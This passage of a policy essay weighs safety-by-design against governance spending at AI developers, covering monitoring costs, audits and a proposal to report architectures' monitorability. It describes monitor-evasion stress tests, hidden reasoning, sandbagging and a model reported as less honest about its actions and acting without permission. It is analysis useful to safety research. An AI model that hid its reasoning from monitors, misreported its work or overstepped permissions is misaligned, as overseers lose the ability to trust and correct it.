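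"Too little" also needs a standard. Suppose a design measure costs a developer $c$, earns or saves it $b$, and is worth $s$ to everyone else because it lowers the risk of harm. A developer that looks only to its own interest adopts the measure if $b > c$. Society as a whole gains if $b + s > c$. The developer therefore under-invests in the measures for which

$$b < c < b + s.$$

For example, a measure might cost 10 million dollars, save the developer 4 million and be worth 20 million to other people. The developer would lose 6 million by adopting it, even though everyone together would gain 14 million.

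### Designs that pay for themselves

Most measures for training stability fall outside this gap because the developer gets the benefit. The K2 Team's rollbacks wasted its own computing time. Without being required to, the Qwen Team developed Gated Residual, which gave it steadier training and a lower loss, and DeepSeek accepted 6.7% more training time for mHC because the model improved.

Developers gain a great deal from better methods. Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more compute, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, made the same point on the same day, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Most of the Claude models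 Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

Algorithmic progress covers much more than architecture, though. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports, from Kaplan's article, that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss after pre-training (0.904 and 0.902) but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. Kaplan's explanation is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing that loss. These figures show that developers have a strong incentive to improve their methods, but they don't show how much developers spend on architecture.

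Developers benefit less from other design measures. Protection against prompt injection is an intermediate case. A business that lets a model read its email wants that protection and may pay for it, and labelling every token by its source adds almost no computation. Developers are more likely to under-invest in limits on hidden reasoning, because avoiding loops might raise training compute by 7% to 22% and much of the benefit would go to people outside the company. A weight-sparse frontier model would cost so much more that it might not be worth building even for society as a whole.

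The evidence that design reduces risk is uneven. It is strong for failed training runs, because developers have tested design changes in models with hundreds of billions of parameters. For misuse and loss of control, the encouraging results come mostly from far smaller models, often tested against attackers who did not adapt to the defenses.

### What is known about spending

The most detailed public count covers research papers. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight topics, based on titles and abstracts. They divided credit for each paper among institutions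 by their share of its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

By this count, 16% of the companies' 1,527 papers dealt with safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities' 3,578. The companies increasingly concentrated on model alignment and on testing and evaluation. Alignment in this study means fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are training methods, and testing is a form of inspection. This focus seems at first to support the claim that companies neglect design.

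But Strauss and colleagues think companies neglect research on models in actual use, which is the kind of evidence regulators and auditors need. Only 4% of company papers covered areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation or persuasion, and just six dealt with behavioural risks such as flattery and persuasion. No paper in the collection, including those from universities, covered addiction or the risk of users forming relationships with a model, and only four addressed moderation and filtering. Anyone who uses these counts to show that companies spend too little on design would also have to accept that they spend too little on some governance research.

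Published papers are a poor measure of internal work. The number of papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be withholding research for competitive reasons. The count leaves out system cards, the reports companies publish about the safety of their models. It also gives a paper about a huge training run the same weight as one about a small survey.

The sorting can also miss design work, since a paper on a steadier residual stream would probably count as general AI research even if the change made the model more predictable. The sample includes no Chinese companies, although DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI published much of the best evidence on stable training.

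Figures on compute are newer but even more limited. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three measures that the company wants competitors to publish too, including the share of compute that goes to safety. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that, in a sample week, safety took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and 12% of the compute for research that AI itself carried out. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) dates the week to 13 to 20 July and mentions alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of safety work.

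These percentages can't be used to test the under-investment argument, because they combine interpretability and evaluations in one total. They probably also understate safety work. Anthropic counted compute that helped safety and capability equally as capability work, so a design that made training both more stable and more efficient might not be counted as safety work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caveat that some safety research depends more on people than on compute. One week at one company also may not be typical of the industry, or even of Anthropic.

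Spending figures are harder to find. According to The Indian Express article *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic's draft investor prospectus did not disclose how much the company spends on safety research, but described the returns on its safety investments as unclear.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that every company log each job on its processors, with details such as the user, the model and the type of work, and publish the totals. Their aim is to verify a slowdown in AI development, but the totals would also give better data on how companies use their compute. In their example, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20% with one.

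With extra auditing, they think the error could stay at about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to confirm a cut from 66% to 20%. But if the error is in percentage points of total compute, it would be as large as the whole share Anthropic reported for safety research, which would make the measurement much less useful for tracking that research. Separating design from other safety work would also require finer labels.

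The claim that developers invest too little in design rests mainly on an argument about incentives. That argument is convincing for measures that reduce capability and mainly protect outsiders, but there is no public estimate of how large the shortfall is.

### What governance asks of developers

Companies began with voluntary policies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the policies of 12 developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and NVIDIA, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found nine common elements. All 12 policies contain safeguards for deployed models and some form of accountability, and 11 cover protecting model weights from theft. Nine set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, that trigger stronger protections. Eight describe conditions for halting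 development, and seven commit the developer to testing a model's full abilities.

None of the nine elements requires a particular architecture. A developer could use a design measure as one of its safeguards, such as removing a model's knowledge of virology, or it could filter the model's outputs instead.

Laws and agreements have added to these policies:

| Source of the duty | Status | What it asks for |
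|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, helps companies show compliance with the EU's AI Act | Measurable tiers for each systemic risk, at least one of them above the model's current level |
| California's SB 53 | State law | A published safety framework that the developer follows, including thresholds for catastrophic risk |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Internal safety teams and outside auditors |

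OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its existing practices meet the Californian and European requirements. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies agreed under the accord to have their safety teams and auditors in place by 31 December 2026. The accord's minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside evaluators under the same accord. The evaluators can see unreleased models, source code and training data when needed for an evaluation.

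Much of what developers do for safety is hard to classify as either design or governance. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes reviews at three stages: research, employee use and public release. During research, the company relies mainly on sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and monitoring. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of isolation. Once a model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on system-level controls. It also requires a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the model is safe enough for the next stage.

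Reviews and safety cases are governance, but sandboxes and monitors are external safeguards that engineers have to build. Counting all of these as compliance work overstates how much effort goes into paperwork.

### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI has published an estimate that its monitoring adds 20% to the inference compute it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Small classifiers read the model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. If the monitored inference made up 40% of a company's compute, the monitoring would add 8% to the total.

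Developers have also delayed training. OpenAI said stricter security for research systems caused significant costs and delays. In August 2026, it said it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a research model got limited internet access on 20 September. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

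These costs are large, but they come from safeguards and from pauses to repair them, not from writing frameworks, filing reports or answering auditors. The argument for moving effort out of compliance depends on how much a company spends on those compliance tasks. If legal compliance takes a few dozen people at a company that spends billions on compute, moving all of them to design would change little. The case is stronger if compliance regularly delays research.

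Monitoring also relies on a limited number of human reviewers. About 30,000 AI agents ran at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. Its automated monitors sent reviewers about 50 high-priority cases a week, according to Business Today. That is a modest load for a large company, though it depends on how well the monitors select cases.

### The argument that inspection cannot add quality

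*You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System*, an article on the European Commission discussion site Futurium, makes the case for design most directly. It starts from W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician who told Japanese manufacturers in 1950 to stop depending on inspection for quality. Inspection finds some defects after production but doesn't prevent them. The article applies this argument to AI developers, who test models, filter outputs and correct behaviour after it appears.

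It gives three reasons why inspection should work even less well for AI than for cars or medicines. Developers can release a model to hundreds of millions of people within months of training it. Users then enter prompts that nobody tested. And unlike a cracked weld, the internal cause of a bad output is mostly invisible to inspectors.

A simple formula separates the two approaches. If a model takes $N$ actions, a share $f$ of them are harmful and the monitor misses a share $m$ of the harmful ones, the number of harmful actions that get through is

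$$N \times f \times m.$$

Design mainly lowers $f$, the rate of harmful actions, and inspection lowers $m$, the share of them it misses. Anthropic's monitor screened more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. If all of these were harmful and the monitor caught 90% of such actions, about 2,400 would have got through. A design change that halved the number of harmful actions would cut this to about 1,200, as would a monitor that caught 95%. Doing both would cut it to about 600.

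By this reasoning, inspection can reduce harm as effectively as design, so Deming's principle does not settle whether developers under-invest in design. Automated monitoring can grow with use if the company keeps paying for the extra compute, contrary to the article's claim that inspection capacity never keeps up with deployment.

The point about invisible causes is stronger. If monitors can't recognise a kind of harm, $m$ is close to 1 for that kind, and only a lower $f$ will help. Design also affects $m$. An architecture that lets a model do more reasoning without writing it down could make every monitor less effective, while a more readable one could make inspection easier.

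The article's historical examples are less convincing. It blames the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, on an attempt to correct a design problem through inspection. But MCAS, the flight-control software at the centre of both crashes, was part of the aircraft's design. A reader named Remy Wehrung replied that aviation is also an example of how certification and redundancy can make a system very safe, and that mature industries combine safe design with monitoring and later oversight.

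The author is also promoting a product, a method called ATLAS that is supposed to stabilise a model's internal representations during training and use. The article gives no technical details or test results for ATLAS, so it offers no evidence for its prediction that such methods will make inspection budgets obsolete.

### What competition does to costly measures

Competition is a better argument for the shortfall. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost revenue. A developer that gives up an efficient architecture bears that disadvantage alone, while everyone shares the reduction in risk. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will unilaterally accept outside evaluators in its offices but will slow down only if the rest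 of the industry does too.

Companies do sometimes accept such losses alone. Anthropic's six-week delay is an example, though Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company could check the original date. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. Both companies lost time, but neither had to permanently give up a more efficient architecture, which would put it at a disadvantage in every later model.

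Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that competition can also reward caution. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. Customers sometimes have a similar effect.

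This can work for practices that recruits and customers know about. It is unlikely to work for a trade-off inside a secret architecture, because outsiders can't tell which company made the safer choice. The competition argument therefore supports the claim that developers under-invest in costly designs, but it doesn't support moving effort away from governance. If a careful company falls behind a careless one, an obvious remedy is a rule or disclosure duty that applies to both.

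### The case for rules and audits

Suppose five companies each account for a fifth of the total risk, and a new design would halve the risk from any company that adopts it. Total risk falls by 10% if only one cautious company adopts the design and by 50% if a rule leads all five to adopt it, so the same technical work reduces risk five times as much with the rule.

Developers make this argument too. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI wants international standards partly because they can solve collective action problems, in which each company would prefer a safer outcome but none wants to pay for it alone. The standards would set a minimum level of rigour for technical safeguards. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* goes further and argues that governments must now do more than require transparency. Both companies would help to shape such rules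 and might benefit from them, but the reasoning holds regardless of who makes it.

Audits and tests also find faults that a developer might otherwise miss or ignore. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI research and development, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey with a small sample and questions that were not detailed enough. METR did not find that the model was dangerous, but a developer that uses such reports to decide whether to proceed needs to know when their arguments are weak.

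OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra found faults in the model itself. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Deming would say that the tests came too late to prevent these faults. But because of the tests, OpenAI withheld the model from the public, and it planned to train the base model further instead of discarding it.

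Governance has a further advantage as long as no design has been shown to work against the most serious risks. Requiring today's most promising architecture might lock in a mistake, whereas requiring evidence of safety lets developers choose a design that can provide it. Guaranteed safe AI, which has a built-in verifier, would be one way to provide that evidence if anyone could build it for a general-purpose model.

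Technical progress can also make rules outdated. IT之家 reports that, according to McCandlish, a threshold of $10^{26}$ training operations had left the model behind the Hugging Face incident outside the scope of regulation. Anthropic once supported that threshold as a starting point for California's law. Since June 2026 it has instead recommended $10^{25}$, along with attention to what models can do. Even the lower threshold would exclude the K2 flagship, which took about $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train. Better architectures are part of the reason a compute-based rule covers less over time.

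### Do design and governance compete for the same resources?

Anthropic's prospectus says that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express. This suggests a different trade-off from the one the under-investment argument rests on, in which less governance would mean more design.

In Anthropic's sample week, 6% of research compute went to safety. Moving one percentage point of research compute from other work to safety design would increase the total for safety by about a sixth and reduce the rest by only about 1%. Taking the same amount from evaluations instead would leave the total for safety unchanged and reduce the company's ability to find faults.

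Many governance and design staff can't do each other's jobs well either. A lawyer who writes compliance reports, for example, can't design a mixture of experts. But some skills overlap. Researchers who build evaluations could study interpretability instead, and engineers who secure a research cluster could work on training systems.

OpenAI's security work, for example, competed with its other work, including safety and alignment. In August 2026, a significant number of its training and evaluation jobs were on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems. Help Net Security reports that the company moved safety and alignment work first, which reduced the delay to that work but did not eliminate it. Tight deadlines for new safety teams and auditors could also cause shortages, since few people have the right experience.

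In other cases, governance work contributes to design. One of OpenAI's four outside evaluators, the interpretability company Goodfire, will study models during training to help find faults. ITPro reports that this work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. They will get evidence while they can still change the model. Anthropic has also promised not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research during its first 14 days, though safety work is exempt. If it keeps this promise, safety researchers will be able to use the newest model two weeks before capabilities researchers can.

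Design and governance work can compete for a particular engineer or for time in a particular month, but there is little evidence that governance as a whole displaces design. Both could draw far more people and compute from work on more capable models than from each other.

### Redwood's proposal to report on architecture

Rules can also target design directly. In September 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out three kinds of information that companies should give the public about hidden reasoning. It does not call for a ban on any architecture.

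Companies would first report their models' opaque serial depth, the longest unreadable stretch of computation. The report would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes the company never plans to release. Redwood includes prototypes because a company can abandon a design more easily at that stage.

A company could disclose its model's depth without publishing the architecture, by stating it as a multiple of the depth of a well-known open model, calculated the same way. If its method gave 5,000 steps for the open model and 15,000 for its own, it would report a ratio of three. The ratio avoids the problem that different definitions of a step give very different totals. Outside evaluators could check the figure by interviewing employees, who would also have a way to report false statements to them.

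Measuring depth alone would miss some changes. For example, agents might pass each other stored activations, which could allow a lot of hidden communication while adding little depth. A model can also get better at hidden reasoning through training or scale. According to IT之家, Kaplan acknowledges that more capable pre-trained models can do more reasoning without showing it in the chain of thought.

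Redwood Research therefore suggests a second measurement, which compares a model's ability without written reasoning to its overall ability. Suppose past models gained four points without written reasoning for every five they gained overall. A new architecture that gained nine points without written reasoning and five overall would have improved hidden reasoning disproportionately, regardless of its depth.

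The second kind of information is direct evidence of monitorability. Companies would run stress tests and give outside experts the full results about every six months, and possibly whenever a new method greatly increased depth. In one type of test, a model has an ordinary main task and a harmful side task, such as repairing a server while secretly copying its passwords. Researchers first tell the model to avoid detection, then optimise the prompt, then fine-tune the model to hide its actions. If it still can't complete the side task without a monitor noticing, its reasoning is reasonably easy to monitor. The fine-tuning matters because a model might otherwise perform below its true ability.

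Finally, each company would publish a policy on architectures that allow more hidden reasoning. The policy would state how the company identifies them, what test results would show that one is still easy to monitor, and how much performance the company would give up for monitorability. Redwood also wants companies to disclose roughly what share of research compute and how many researchers they devote to such architectures. These figures would provide some of the spending data missing from the under-investment debate, but on riskier designs rather than safer ones.

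Part of this already has a counterpart in European rules. The 2025 position paper asked developers for monitorability results, and the EU code of practice has them report those results to the EU's AI Office, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026). Unless the office makes the reports public, outside scientists will have less to work with than if developers published the results, as Redwood wants.

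The main drawback is that companies would have to share some intellectual property. Redwood Research accepts this, and argues that the public interest in seeing these trade-offs is strong enough to justify it. Competitors could learn from even a single number. If a company's reported depth suddenly tripled, they would know that an architecture with much more hidden computation had worked well enough to scale up, and they might copy it. Reporting could therefore speed up the move toward hidden computation that it was meant to restrain.

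Outside access does not remove this problem. METR saw confidential evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers could see which conclusions depended on redacted material but could not check the reasoning.

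Companies have accepted similar competitive disadvantages when they thought the reason was good enough. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* published the company's record of pre-training loss because OpenAI wanted shared safety measures for the industry, even though this gave competitors a clearer view of its position. Anthropic then published its own loss record and a limit on the training compute of most of its 2026 models, and McCandlish admitted that disclosing the compute harmed the company's competitive position. A rough depth ratio would probably reveal less than a loss curve about how good a company's models are, but more about how they work. If competitors published theirs at the same time, they would at least share the disadvantage, and a common standard would make this easier to arrange than leaving the decision to each company.
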